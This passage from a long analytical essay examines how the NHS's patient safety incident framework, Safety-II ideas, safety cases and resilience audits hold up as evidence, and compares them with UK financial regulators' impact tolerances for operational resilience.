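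To check that, an inspector would need a claim about the ward. For example, a trust could promise that no patient will wait more than an hour past the due time for a critical medicine, whatever stops the electronic prescribing system. The hour is only an illustration, and clinicians would have to set the limit for each medicine. The trust could then rehearse the failure with the real system running in reserve, and record how long each dose took. PSIRF does not require any such claim.

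In practice, the plans mostly address familiar harms. Imperial College London's *National State of Patient Safety 2024* (2024) includes an analysis of published plans, which found six problems that many organisations were tackling, including pressure ulcers and falls. Working on these is a sensible use of limited money, but it is close to Safety-I because the harms are already well known and many have proven remedies.

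### What the evaluations found

NHS England cites an independent evaluation of the seventeen early adopters, which found widespread support for PSIRF among its users. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether fewer patients came to harm.

The main national evaluation, *The Response Study*, set out to follow the introduction of PSIRF as it happened. Nottingham University Business School gives the study's dates as May 2022 to August 2025. As part of the study, *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English NHS before PSIRF. Root cause analysis was the most common method, and in one survey 27 of 29 mental health trusts named it as their main one. In another survey, of staff who had reported an incident, only 28% had received feedback on the action taken, 33% thought the main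 problem had been resolved, and 60% had seen similar incidents since.

This is a baseline, so it doesn't show whether PSIRF works. A good test would be to ask staff the same questions now and see whether the 60% has fallen.

Challinor and colleagues compared investigations before and after the change at one large mental health trust. The trust completed 28 comprehensive investigations in the final year studied under the old framework and seven in the year studied under PSIRF. The researchers scored all seven new reports and a random seven of the old ones from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of quality. The average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. Three aspects showed statistically significant improvement: involving the people affected, using a systems approach, and making collaborative, evidence-based recommendations about the system. All three are instructions in PSIRF, so the scores mainly show that investigators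 followed them.

The recommendations are less encouraging. The new reports contained more than twice as many as the old ones, but most recommendations in both sets fell into the weakest category, administrative controls such as training and procedures. Reminders to follow existing policy and checks on compliance made up about 19% of the old recommendations and about 30% of the new ones. The old reports included six recommendations to change the workforce, the physical environment or the commissioning of services, and the new reports included none. With seven reports in each group, one or two unusual cases could account for these differences, and Challinor and colleagues describe the types of recommendation as similar overall. Still, reminders to follow policy are meant to bring work-as-done back to work-as-imagined, so it is odd that a framework with roots in Safety-II produced so many.

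The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems across the NHS in England, had a wider but less systematic view. Its *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* draws on feedback from hundreds of investigation leads and safety specialists who attended HSSIB courses, and on HSSIB's own use of the PSIRF tools. The attendees were probably keener than average, but they still described uneven implementation. A summary of the findings by the law firm Bevan Brittan (2025) lists training with too little practice, investigators short of time who still relied on written statements, and integrated care boards that struggled to coordinate investigations across several providers. The lack of central funding may have contributed to the variation.

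Bevan Brittan also cites reporting by the *Health Service Journal* on seven cases, covering nine people, in which coroners raised concerns about inadequate PSIRF reports or the absence of any safety investigation. The firm replies that PSIRF and coroners serve different purposes. This is a fair answer to the concern about inadequate reports, because NHS England deliberately keeps questions about the cause of death out of PSIRF, but it doesn't address the missing investigations. A trust that is free to decide what to investigate can decide badly, and bad decisions were easier to spot under a fixed threshold, even though the threshold was wasteful.

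### The problem of evidence for Safety-II itself

Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) are sympathetic to Safety-II, but report in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* that studies that develop, test and evaluate a Safety-II intervention seem scarce. Researchers have used FRAM, which maps how variations in different activities combine, in a wide range of healthcare settings, but they often have difficulty showing that anything improved. FRAM helps an analyst describe how work varies but gives little guidance on what to do next, beyond dampening the variation.

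Verhagen and colleagues suggest looking again at past successes. The Michigan Keystone project used a supply cart, a checklist and a change of culture to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters. People usually credit the cart and the checklist. Verhagen and colleagues propose that it also mattered that teams had to redesign their daily practice and adapt the checklist to their own wards. They may be right, but a checklist that prevents infections is also a textbook success for Safety-I, so we can't tell from the project which view deserves the credit.

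Judging Safety-II by Safety-I measures, such as the rate of adverse events, is less paradoxical than Verhagen and colleagues suggest. If more things go right and the number of patients stays the same, fewer things go wrong, and hospital failures are common enough to count. But adverse events mostly reflect ordinary conditions, which is a better reason to want other measures. A hospital could halve its infections and still have no reserve for a night when its computers fail. To assess that reserve, Verhagen and colleagues suggest borrowing from education, where assessors use portfolios to judge competences that people will need in uncertain conditions. They leave developing such a measure to future studies.

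### A thousand lives a year

In 2019, the NHS estimated that from 2023/24 its strategy could prevent nearly 1,000 deaths a year and cut the annual cost of care by £100 million. By June 2023, NHS England said it was halfway to those figures, and in April 2025 it announced that it was achieving the full impact. The update gives figures by programme.

| Programme | Reported effect | What staff did |
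|---|---|---|
| Maternity and neonatal care | 1,499 newborn lives saved; 518 fewer premature babies with cerebral palsy | Gave steroids and magnesium sulphate, and managed the umbilical cord better |
| Medicines safety | 1,900 deaths prevented; £9 million saved in admissions | Managed long-term opioids better, among other measures |
| National safety alerts | 160 lives and £13.5 million saved a year | Identified emerging risks centrally and acted on them |
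| Martha's Rule | 129 potentially life-saving interventions in six months | Let patients, families and staff request a rapid review |
| PSIRF | No figure for lives or money | Changed how trusts respond to incidents |

The first two programmes, which supply the largest figures, are close to pure Safety-I. In each, the harm and a remedy were already known, and the NHS got more staff to use the remedy. NHS England's only reported result for PSIRF is that providers feel better able to identify priorities and act quickly. These figures don't support crediting the thousand lives to Safety-II. They also rely on estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and several cover different or unstated periods, so adding them up wouldn't give an annual total.

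Martha's Rule is the programme closest to adaptive capacity, although NHS England doesn't present it that way. A mother who thinks her child is getting worse can call for a review without knowing what is causing it, so the rule covers causes that nobody listed. Between September 2024 and February 2025, people made 2,389 calls, and 57 of them led to urgent admission to high-dependency or intensive care. Without a comparison group, we don't know how many of those patients ward staff would have identified anyway. To turn the rule into a bounded response claim, a hospital would have to add a deadline for the review and a limit on the harm it is meant to prevent.

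National outcome data don't show whether the NHS's changes made care safer either. Imperial College London compared 22 safety measures with their values in its 2022 report and found that 12 had worsened. Neonatal deaths had risen from 1.3 to 1.5 per 1,000 live births by 2022. This doesn't refute NHS England's claim to have saved newborn lives, because the rise might otherwise have been steeper. The findings also aren't evidence against PSIRF, because most of the data describe care up to 2023, before or just as trusts were adopting it. Imperial also didn't test whether the changes in the measures were statistically significant.

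### Safety cases for software and for care pathways

The NHS also has experience with safety cases, which developed separately from Safety-II. Its two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software, both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2018) note a growing interest in such cases for medical devices and health IT. Like the insulin pump, a software product has a boundary, and someone can list the hazards within it, though the list may be incomplete.

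A care pathway, the route a patient takes through a service, is much harder to define. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied what they describe as the first documented attempt to write safety cases for such pathways. Clinical teams at nine hospital sites took part between 2011 and 2016, working on problems such as prescribing errors, handovers and the treatment of sepsis. The researchers carried out 143 interviews and analysed the 13 safety cases the teams produced. The teams wrote each case for their hospital's own senior leadership, and no regulator was involved.

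The teams were good at finding hazards. The typical case listed 22, and one listed 99 ways the pathway could fail. Because staff had to describe the pathway, they asked about it and learned how colleagues really worked. One participant said that even after years in a hospital "there's still things you didn't realise actually went on". A method from the Safety-I tradition therefore revealed a good deal of work-as-done.

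The teams had far more trouble claiming that the pathway was safe. None of the 13 cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument. No team explicitly discussed whether it had reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable, the usual standard for a safety case. Some listed their project's activities instead. One team told its board that "our processes are unsafe", which was brave and probably more useful than a weak claim of safety.

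Inexperience explains part of this, since clinicians had to learn hazard analysis and argument-writing on top of their normal jobs. But many of the worst hazards were outside the teams' control. They came from staffing levels, computer systems that couldn't exchange data, and delays in discharging patients, which hospital boards often couldn't fix either. Any claim about adaptive capacity would have the same problem. A ward copes with a bad night partly by drawing on spare nurses, spare beds and someone senior who is free to help, and the ward team decides almost none of that. Whoever makes the claim would have to control those reserves, or at least have a firm promise from the people who do.

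Senior leaders also worried that a safety case draws attention to risks that have not yet hurt anyone, while the same hospital has other risks that already have. One leader feared spending money on "a wheel that has been made very squeaky" while worse problems elsewhere went unfunded. Another pointed out that a hospital could write hundreds of safety cases and nobody would read them. Liberati and colleagues note that their study can't show what would have happened if a regulator had required the cases. Hospitals might have found the money to reduce more of the risks, but they might also have written thirteen confident safety claims.

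### NHS England on safety management systems

A safety management system is an organisation's standing arrangement for managing safety, usually made up of a policy, risk management, assurance and a safety culture. Airlines and nuclear operators have them. In 2022, NHS Providers presented the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) as a major step towards one for the NHS. NHS England wrote in the framework of developing a methodical approach to risk "as used in other high-risk industries".

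NHS England's later position is more cautious. In a statement that takes account of the government's 2025 review of patient safety, it accepts that the NHS has no formally defined safety management system, though many of the components exist at varying levels of maturity. It rejects a "lift and shift" of systems from other industries, and wants organisations to design for the realities of healthcare, test changes with the people who will run them, and prefer flexibility to bureaucracy. It offers these principles to organisations that are keen to explore the approach, and sets no deadline for adopting a safety management system.

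The caution is understandable after the experience of the nine hospital sites, but it leaves a gap in any argument for adaptive capacity. A claim about future response needs an owner who keeps the evidence current and notices when reserves are running low, and a safety management system would normally provide one.

Most general practices don't have to follow PSIRF. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026), published in June, evaluates the second year of a pilot in general practice. NHS England says its next steps on safety management systems are to write an updated patient safety strategy and to work with researchers in Yorkshire and the Humber, who are mapping existing arrangements and designing improvements with two NHS organisations.

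## How can an inspector audit adaptive capacity?

An integrated care board can approve an NHS trust's incident response plan without finding out how a ward copes on a bad night. An inspector who wanted to find out would have little guidance. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation regulator, describes resilience as an ability to function safely, or as well as possible, whatever the conditions, which is another open-ended claim about adaptation. In *Auditing Resilience in Risk Control and Safety Management Systems*, Hale, Guldenmund and Goossens point out that discussing resilience has only academic value if nobody can assess it before an accident.

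Researchers and regulators have tried comparing what managers say with what staff do, auditing the management that keeps safety equipment and people ready, and asking staff to score their own organisation.

### Comparing the board's account with the ward

Leistikow and Bal, one of whom worked for the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate, propose that inspectors check for consistency. A care provider that wants to move away from rigid guidelines first has to explain which structures and processes it would use to respond to an unforeseen situation. The inspector discusses this account with the board, then visits the site to check whether it matches the experience of the people doing the work.

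Suppose a hospital board says that the nurse in charge of any shift can call in extra staff without asking a manager. An inspector visits a ward at ten in the evening and asks the nurse in charge whom she would ring if two colleagues went home sick. If she has the names and numbers, her answer supports the board's claim. If she says she would need approval from an office that closes at six, the inspector has found a defeater for the claim without having to predict what will go wrong on that ward.

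Britain's offshore regulator was doing something similar by 1995. Blackmore and Shannon (1995), of the Health and Safety Executive, describe an audit of senior managers that has no fixed format. Inspectors judge whether there is a clear link between the people who make decisions and the realities of safety at the worksite. Blackmore and Shannon quote a description of the top managers at Occidental, which ran the Piper Alpha platform, as neither uncaring nor interested only in profit. Well-meaning managers can still be badly wrong about their own platform, so an inspector learns too little by interviewing only them.

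The Dutch inspectorate has tried regulating through conversation in disability care. National policy moved away from preset indicators, and providers began to submit an annual Quality Report in any format they liked. Inspectors assessed the report and used it to start a discussion. Several providers then started writing guidelines for these reports. Leistikow and Bal read this as unease about the lack of structure, which is understandable, because providers want to know what inspectors consider a good report. But if many providers follow one template, inspectors will learn less from the reports about how the providers differ.

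Inspectors can also watch the work. Dutch, English and Scottish inspectors use the Short Observational Framework for Inspection, a method for judging the care of people with dementia by observation. Observation shows them work-as-done, though usually on an ordinary day.

Another Dutch example shows how quickly providers respond to a requirement. The inspectorate required them to offer peer support to employees involved in serious adverse events. According to its internal data, the share of investigation reports that mentioned peer support rose from 40% in 2013 to 100% by 2016. Staff who get support after one such event may well cope better with the next. However, the figures count mentions in reports, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better support rather than better report-writing.

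Leistikow and Bal also see a role for quality registries, databases in which hospitals record their everyday results for a disease or treatment. Registries show how performance varies, which managers should monitor under Safety-II. After the inspectorate tied some of its hospital indicators to registries, hospitals across the country adopted the colorectal surgery registry within two years. But the Parkinson's disease registry collapsed in 2019 because it took too much administrative work, and the reporting was too poor for anyone to use the results to improve care.

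The consistency check has a more basic limit: accounts can be consistent and still be mistaken. If the board says the hospital would get through a staff shortage by cancelling operations, and the nurses agree, the two accounts match whether or not cancelling operations would free enough people. The inspector still needs a standard for what is good enough. Leistikow and Bal propose that regulators and providers agree on what counts as care going "right", and that regulators check that each provider achieves a minimum level of it. They admit this is harder than it seems. A surgeon and a patient may define "right" differently, and a patient who comes to no harm hasn't necessarily had good care.

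Leistikow and Bal conclude that regulation can probably never rest on Safety-II alone, because patients, politicians and the public have to trust that the regulator will step in when care falls short. In their example, a patient dies after a doctor orders an ultrasound and nobody carries it out. A pure Safety-II investigation would study why ordered ultrasounds usually do happen, and the public would probably see that as dodging responsibility. Leistikow and Bal would also investigate why this one did not. This seems right, and it applies before an accident too. An inspector who finds the board and the ward in complete agreement still has to ask whether patients are coming to harm.

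### Auditing the management behind each barrier

An inspector has something more definite to examine at a chemical plant. The ARAMIS project (Accidental Risk Assessment Methodology for Industries) began in 2002 to assess major hazards at companies under the EU's Seveso rules on chemical accidents. Its method rates the severity of possible accidents, the effectiveness of safety management and the vulnerability of the plant's surroundings. *Development Of Barrier-oriented Audit Protocols And Safety Culture Questionnaires* (Duijm, Andersen and colleagues, 2005) describes the management part, an audit and a safety culture questionnaire. The project tested both at a few Dutch and Danish sites.

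The analyst begins with a technical model of the plant that identifies the critical equipment and the ways a major accident could happen. The company then says which barriers it uses to control each scenario. A barrier could be a relief valve, or an operator who shuts down a pump when an alarm sounds. The auditor examines the management processes that keep these barriers working, such as proper design, installation, inspection, maintenance and replacement for the valve, and the training and procedures that let the operator make the right decision in time. Later research calls these processes "delivery systems", and the paper *Delivery systems* uses competence as its main example.

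Hale and colleagues critically examined how well this approach audits resilience. One strength is that the auditor can trace a particular accident to a particular barrier, and then to the people who maintain it, so a well-written safety policy does little to help a plant pass. Much of what the auditor examines also helps in situations nobody listed. An operator who understands why a pump overheats is more likely to handle an unfamiliar fault than one who has only memorised the alarm. This is close to what Woltjer and colleagues call base adaptive capacity, the part an organisation prepares in advance.

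The weakness is that the audit depends entirely on the list of scenarios. Hale and colleagues consider it essential that the list covers every potential accident with major consequences, because analysts may otherwise miss one that later proves significant. The insulin pump's manufacturer had the same problem with its hazard log. If a company cut each shift to exactly the number of people that the listed barriers require, the plant could maintain every barrier and still have nobody to spare for a fault that isn't on the list. It would have lost most of its slack, but an auditor who judges staffing barrier by barrier would find nothing wrong.

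Hale and colleagues also link resilience to a dynamic view of risk control. An auditor can check, for example, whether the company revised its scenarios after it changed a raw material last year. A revision is useful evidence that the company habitually updates its scenarios, but it doesn't show that the company will notice the next change in time.

ARAMIS also aimed to include management quality in its assessment of a site's total risk. This is difficult because, as *Delivery systems* notes, assessors often rate management on an ordinal scale, which ranks the ratings but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Someone therefore has to decide how much the chance of a stuck valve falls when maintenance improves from "adequate" to "good". Failure records can help with valves, but it is hard to see what evidence would help in the same way with an operator's ability to improvise.

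An auditor could also study resilience without starting from barriers or past accidents. Huber, van Wijgerden and colleagues (2008), in *Learning From Organizational Incidents*, note that safety improvements have long come from evaluating incident reports and analysing errors and violations, and that newer work in safety science challenges the thinking behind this approach. Suppose a team of auditors visits a chemical site with an almost spotless record and judges it ill-equipped for future risks. If they are right, they have found a weakness that the accident record did not show. But only later events could show whether they are right, and a company that disagreed could point to its excellent record.

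### Scoring the four abilities

Hollnagel designed the Resilience Analysis Grid, later renamed the Resilience Assessment Grid, to make such judgments more systematic. He argues in *RAG*, the epilogue to *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, that resilience is something a system does, so counting accidents cannot measure it. The grid instead covers the four abilities he identifies: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning.

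The assessor starts with example questions about each ability and must rewrite them for the organisation, because Hollnagel says in *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, that the questions are not for use off the shelf. Staff choose an answer to each question from a graded scale. The assessor then plots the ratings, typically on a radar chart, to show how well the organisation seems to be doing on each ability at that time.

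Suppose a hospital ward asks its staff to rate three aspects of its ability to respond, from 1 (missing) to 5 (excellent). They give it 5 for knowing which events it must be ready for, 4 for how fast it can start a response, and 3 for how long it can keep one going, an average of 4. If monitoring and learning also get 4 but anticipating gets 1, the overall average is a respectable 3.25. But Hollnagel (2010) holds that a system lacking any one of these four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others. The overall average hides the most important result, the 1 for anticipating, so it is better to keep the four scores separate. Even the average for responding assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which nobody has shown.

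Researchers have had to work hard to make the questions usable. *Using the resilience assessment grid to analyse and improve*, which presents a version for hospitals, describes the originals as "high level and abstract". *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant personnel* reports a different problem in the nuclear industry, where staff believed that predefined procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to rely on resilient behaviour. The researchers wrote one new version about a class of anomalies that could lead to a severe accident. In another version, operators mainly answered the questions on responding and monitoring, while the safety staff who develop the procedures mainly answered those on learning and anticipating.

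These changes probably led to better answers, but they also mean that a 4 at the nuclear plant and a 4 at the hospital are answers to different questions. That would matter more to a regulator who wanted to set a pass mark than to an organisation using the grid as intended, to manage its own abilities. The nuclear example also suggests that scores could mislead. Staff might give themselves 5 for responding because they think the procedures cover everything, and that belief should worry an inspector.

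Adapting the questions shows that people can answer them, but to validate the scores, researchers would have to rate many organisations, wait for surprises, and see whether those with higher scores coped better. The closest evidence comes from a different instrument, the safety culture questionnaire, and it is discouraging.

*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) examines a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. Thirty-one of its 76 members completed a 28-item questionnaire in 2013, choosing for each item which of five descriptions best fitted the squadron. They were not told which description represented the most mature culture. A few weeks later, a squadron helicopter struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The questionnaire had rated the squadron as very mature at balancing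 safety against the mission and at handling rule-breaking. The accident investigation, in which the researchers took no part, identified problems in these same two areas as causes. An earlier comparison by Antonsen, involving a major oil and gas incident, had also found that the assessment predicted the opposite of what happened.

The title is an overstatement, because one accident can't establish that high scores predict bad outcomes, and the researchers had to judge which questionnaire item each finding of the investigation belonged to. But the study does show that a reassuring score can come just before an accident with causes in the same areas that were rated highly. The answers also included a warning sign, since 32% of respondents indicated on one item that crews broke rules for operational advantage as well as for safety. The researchers based the assessment on the most common answer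 to each item, which can easily hide the answers of a minority who have noticed a problem.

A questionnaire can mislead even when people answer it honestly. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, treats the answers as espoused values, meaning what members of a group say about themselves. He doubts their accuracy because a culture's core assumptions are hidden even from the people who share them.

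A score of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean an 80% chance of coping. To turn the score into a probability, someone would have to specify which surprises count, how often they come and what counts as coping, then calibrate the score against real outcomes, which are scarce. Even if thirty organisations with the top score each met one serious surprise and all coped, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes that the next surprise will come from the same mix as the last thirty. An organisation can also change after the assessment. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) report that the field has come to see resilience as a "verb" and not a property, which makes an old rating an even weaker guide to what people will do later.

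The grid may be more useful to an inspector for finding disagreements. If managers give the organisation 5 for responding and the night shift gives it 2, the inspector knows where to go next and what to ask.

### When an audit finds a system but doesn't test it

In 2005, a refinery at Texas City exploded and a fuel depot at Buncefield in England caught fire. Allford's *The process safety audit* compares what investigators said about safety audits at the two companies. At Buncefield, the Health and Safety Executive found that auditors had focused on whether systems were in place. They hadn't tested the systems' quality and, "most importantly, did not check whether they were being used or were effective". The panel that reviewed BP's American refineries after Texas City made much the same criticism. BP's audits had mainly verified compliance and the presence of required management systems,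 and BP didn't appear to have used the audits to check whether those systems delivered safe performance.

Audits of adaptive capacity are especially prone to this failure. An auditor can confirm that a plant has an emergency plan, a training record and a list of people on call, but a plant can have all three and still cope badly. Testing adaptive capacity takes more than documents, which are the easiest evidence for auditors to collect.

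Michael Power, who studied auditing across finance, medicine and the environment, argues that auditors have to insulate themselves from an organisation's complexity to make it auditable at all, and that what they then produce is a "certificate of comfort". Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, call Power's view radical but say that it fits their fieldwork, mostly in the chemical industry. An audit can raise the board's confidence without adding to what the board knows about the plant. The board may then look less hard for trouble, and be worse off than if it had no audit and was aware of its ignorance.

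Le Coze and Dupré found that after a few years, site staff knew which answers would satisfy auditors, and auditing had become a routine. Safety staff complained that auditors cared about matters like the visibility of pedestrian crossings, when a faulty process sensor could kill far more people. In one international group, head office used audit results to rank its sites and thought the results were an effective way to monitor safety, but safety managers at the sites disputed their quality.

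The researchers then spent several days at one of the group's sites. The site had a new director who made decisions differently. A younger engineer had replaced its experienced safety manager, and the policies on subcontracting, training and recruitment had changed. Production pressure sometimes forced people to adapt procedures. All of this is relevant to how the site would handle something unexpected, but none of it was in the audits. Two or three trained people typically carried out each audit over two or three days. They checked each part of the safety management system separately, so they had little chance of seeing the combined effect of the changes.

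Some audits may even count adaptation as a fault. The oil company Total inspected 13 of its French sites after four fatal accidents in 2009. In its public report, it described technical standards and procedures as a foundation that staff must not depart from, because doing so could lead to failure. Le Coze and Dupré object that the report contains almost nothing about how people cope when the conditions for following a rule aren't met. They are right, although a company has an obvious reason to stress discipline just after four fatal accidents. In an earlier study that was fairly positive about auditing, Chaplin and Hale concluded that the rating system they examined would be less likely to work in organisations that constantly need to improvise.

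Financial incentives make this worse. Allford notes that companies often tie individual and site rewards to audit scores. A manager whose bonus depends on the score has little reason to tell an inspector that the night shift relies on luck. Allford also cites published advice for both sides of an audit, including an article on how to take control of the audit away from the auditors.

Adding adaptive capacity to the existing paperwork could just produce another document. Accou and Reniers report criticism that safety management systems are bureaucratic and detached from an organisation's core activities, but they would rather build on these systems than discard them. Building on them is probably the practical choice for a regulator, provided that somebody checks on site whether the work matches the documents.

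### Unannounced visits and inspectors who know the work

An inspector who wants to avoid rehearsed answers can arrive without warning. One company in Allford's survey of large multinationals conducted some audits at 24 hours' notice. That leaves little time to tidy up the records, but a site could still add two people to the next night's rota, so a regulator who wanted to see normal staffing would have to give less notice.

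Even a surprise visit will usually fall at a quiet time. If a plant is stretched to its limit on one night in twenty, a visit on a random night has a 5% chance of catching it, and the inspector would need fourteen visits for a better than even chance. It makes more sense to visit at difficult times, such as a holiday weekend or the restart after a long shutdown. Allford says that auditors find these times hard to reach, because start-ups and shutdowns are infrequent and shift workers are often unavailable when the auditor comes. An inspector who can't be there could go through the last night the plant was stretched with the people who worked it, and compare their separate accounts.

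Many of the staff whom Le Coze and Dupré interviewed wanted auditors who know the work, and preferred cross-auditing, in which someone with a similar job elsewhere in the company does the audit. Such a person goes straight to the important issues and can tell a sensible adjustment from a dangerous shortcut, which an outsider with a checklist often can't. Over half of the companies in Allford's survey already used only internal auditors from other sites. He warns that these auditors may identify too closely with the site they audit and share its blind spots. Auditors of AI developers would probably face the same trade-off between expertise and independence.

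Expert auditors can also miss serious problems when they are independent of the site. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came within three-eighths of an inch of a loss-of-coolant accident. Industry peers had earlier reviewed the plant and rated it as high-performing. Le Coze and Dupré consider several explanations, including that the reviewers lacked time, didn't recognise the area as critical, or weren't qualified to challenge what they saw. The first two could happen to very good inspectors, since a reviewer who knows how plants normally fail may still not look where this one is failing.

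Inspectors can partly protect themselves by using several kinds of evidence. *A method for assessing health and safety management systems from the resilience engineering perspective* (2009) combines assessments of the prescribed system, what actually happens on the shop floor, and the results. At the hospital that says its shift leaders can call in extra staff, an inspector would read the rule, ask a night nurse about it without warning, and check how long help took to arrive the last ten times someone called. The board would find it much harder to prepare for all three checks than for an interview. The inspector would still have to decide whether an average wait of fifty minutes is acceptable, and could do so only if the hospital or the regulator had already set a limit, as regulators do when they require exercises with a pass mark.

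## Where do regulators already accept claims about future response?

Regulators of British finance, American nuclear power and American medical software each have ways to get a standard for future response in writing before anything goes wrong. The American offshore oil regulator also had a written standard, in the spill response plan it approved for BP before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

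### Impact tolerances in UK finance

Since March 2022, two British financial regulators have told firms to assume that their services will sometimes fail. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and keeps markets fair, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Under the PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022), a firm identifies its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the firm or, for the largest firms, the financial system. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable disruption. The FCA's version also covers intolerable harm to customers.

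Every tolerance has to include a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day. A firm can add other measures, such as how long the service can run below a certain percentage of normal capacity. The PRA tells firms to ignore what might cause the disruption and how likely it is when they set their tolerances.

A firm's impact tolerance applies whatever the cause of a disruption, but the firm has to stay within it only when the disruption is "severe but plausible". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) accepts that some firms would exceed their tolerances if the power, transport or telecommunications failed.

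Firms also choose their own limits. The PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements* say only that a tolerance must mark the first point at which disruption would pose a risk to the firm or, for the largest firms, to financial stability. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation on its rules asked it to benchmark tolerances across the sector and define "intolerable harm". The FCA's *Building operational resilience* records that the regulator declined to do either because firms and their customers vary so much. It did advise that intolerable harm is much worse than inconvenience and that consumers can't easily recover from it.

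The PRA's example is a firm that looks after securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption its customers can't settle their trades, and after eight its own reputation is in danger, so it works to the six-hour limit. This is sensible, but a firm that wanted a limit it could meet more easily could convince itself that the harm starts after twelve hours, so the justification for the limit matters as much as the test results.

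The evidence goes into a written self-assessment. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the relevant chapter of its rulebook, requires the firm to record:

- its important services and tolerances, with the reasons for each;
- a map of the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs;
- its tests, including the assumptions behind each scenario;
- the weaknesses it has found, and when it will fix them.

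The firm's board must approve the document, and the firm must keep every version for at least six years and give it to the FCA on request. These rules don't require the firm to wait for the regulator to accept the self-assessment before it opens for business, whereas an offshore operator must wait for its safety case to be accepted. "Accept" therefore has a weaker sense here, which is that supervisors read the claim, compare it with what other firms have written, and challenge it where they find it inadequate.

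The FCA expects a firm to tell it when the firm exceeds a tolerance. It can then tell the firm what it thinks is wrong and, if they can't agree, use its legal powers to make the firm take specific steps. Neither regulator wants a firm to meet its deadline regardless of the consequences. In the FCA's view, a bank that restarts an infected system in time but spreads the virus to everyone else has not stayed within tolerance. The PRA likewise says that tolerances shouldn't force firms into inappropriate actions. The people handling an incident therefore know in advance that they have some room to use their judgment, whereas the offshore operator has only a defence afterwards.

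### A payment service on payday

One of the FCA's examples of an important service is an electronic wallet that customers can reach only through the firm's phone app. The FCA gives no tolerance in this example, so all the figures here are invented.

Suppose the firm decides that most customers can manage without the app for an afternoon, but that by evening some can't get home or buy medicine. It sets this tolerance: within eight hours of any disruption, the app will again handle at least 60% of the payments customers try to make.

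The firm then rehearses losing its cloud provider at nine in the morning. Managers take an hour and a half to decide to switch to the standby system, engineers need two hours to start it, and checking customers' balances takes another three. The app is back after six and a half hours, at half past three, with ninety minutes to spare. The standby system can process 15,000 payments an hour. Customers try to make 20,000 in the busiest hour of an ordinary evening, so the standby system handles 75% of them and the firm passes.

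On payday, customers try to make 30,000 payments an hour. The same standby system can now handle only 50% of them, so the firm fails to meet its tolerance even though it recovers just as fast. To meet it, the firm needs capacity for 18,000 payments an hour, or 60%. The FCA's guidance asks firms to set tolerances that are right for peak demand, and a firm that tested only on a quiet day might never discover the shortfall.

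Next, the firm rehearses an attack that corrupts customers' balances. Restoring a clean copy takes four hours and checking it takes five, so the firm is already an hour over its tolerance. Its partner banks then want an outside expert to confirm that the system is clean before they reconnect, which takes another day. The PRA asks firms to test scenarios like this, in which they expect to fail, and asks boards to judge whether the failure is acceptable and explain why to supervisors.

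The two rehearsals cover only two causes, but they also provide evidence about recovery from others. A fire, a flood or a supplier's bankruptcy could each leave the firm without its main system, and the recovery would be much the same. Most of the scenarios that the FCA asks firms to consider describe what the firm has lost (data, key people, buildings, a supplier, technology), with little detail about the cause. The PRA suggests making tests harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer.

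This is probably the cleverest part of the regime, because a payments firm can make a decent list of what it depends on even though nobody can list everything that might happen to it. The map of those dependencies can still be incomplete, as the insulin pump's hazard log was.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees financial stability, also sets a tolerance for payments across the whole financial system. It expects critical payments to go through by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption. The Bank's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that if restoring the service is impossible or would do harm, firms should soften the effects in other ways. For example, a bank might give a customer an overdraft so that she can still buy things.

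Because this limit is a time of day, a fault that is harmless in the morning can be serious in the afternoon. Finextra reports that CHAPS, which carries Britain's high-value payments, broke down for six hours. Afterwards, the Bank said it expected to settle all the payments it had received, and to do so by the end of the day. If the breakdown had begun a few hours later, the Bank would have had much less time to catch up.

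### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the mapping and testing needed to stay within their tolerances. Supervisors have since published several sets of findings, which are more useful than most audit results because some firms had made the kind of claim a regulator should refuse.

In 2024, the Bank of England ran a voluntary exercise that asked a group of firms to work through a suspected, then a confirmed, and then a longer cyber attack on the data used to settle transactions. In *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) report that the firms were good at modelling the scenario and had mature plans for response and recovery. But most didn't have a mature understanding of the Financial Policy Committee's tolerance for payments, and some hadn't tested all the available workarounds.

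In the tabletop exercise, some participants chose to process no payments at all during the disruption, in part because a limited service would make the records harder to reconcile later, and in part because they thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from putting urgent payments first. The FCA replied that a firm which rigidly processed payments in the order they arrived was more likely to break those rules. The participants' reading of the rules would have led to a worse outcome, and the exercise revealed this without disrupting real payments.

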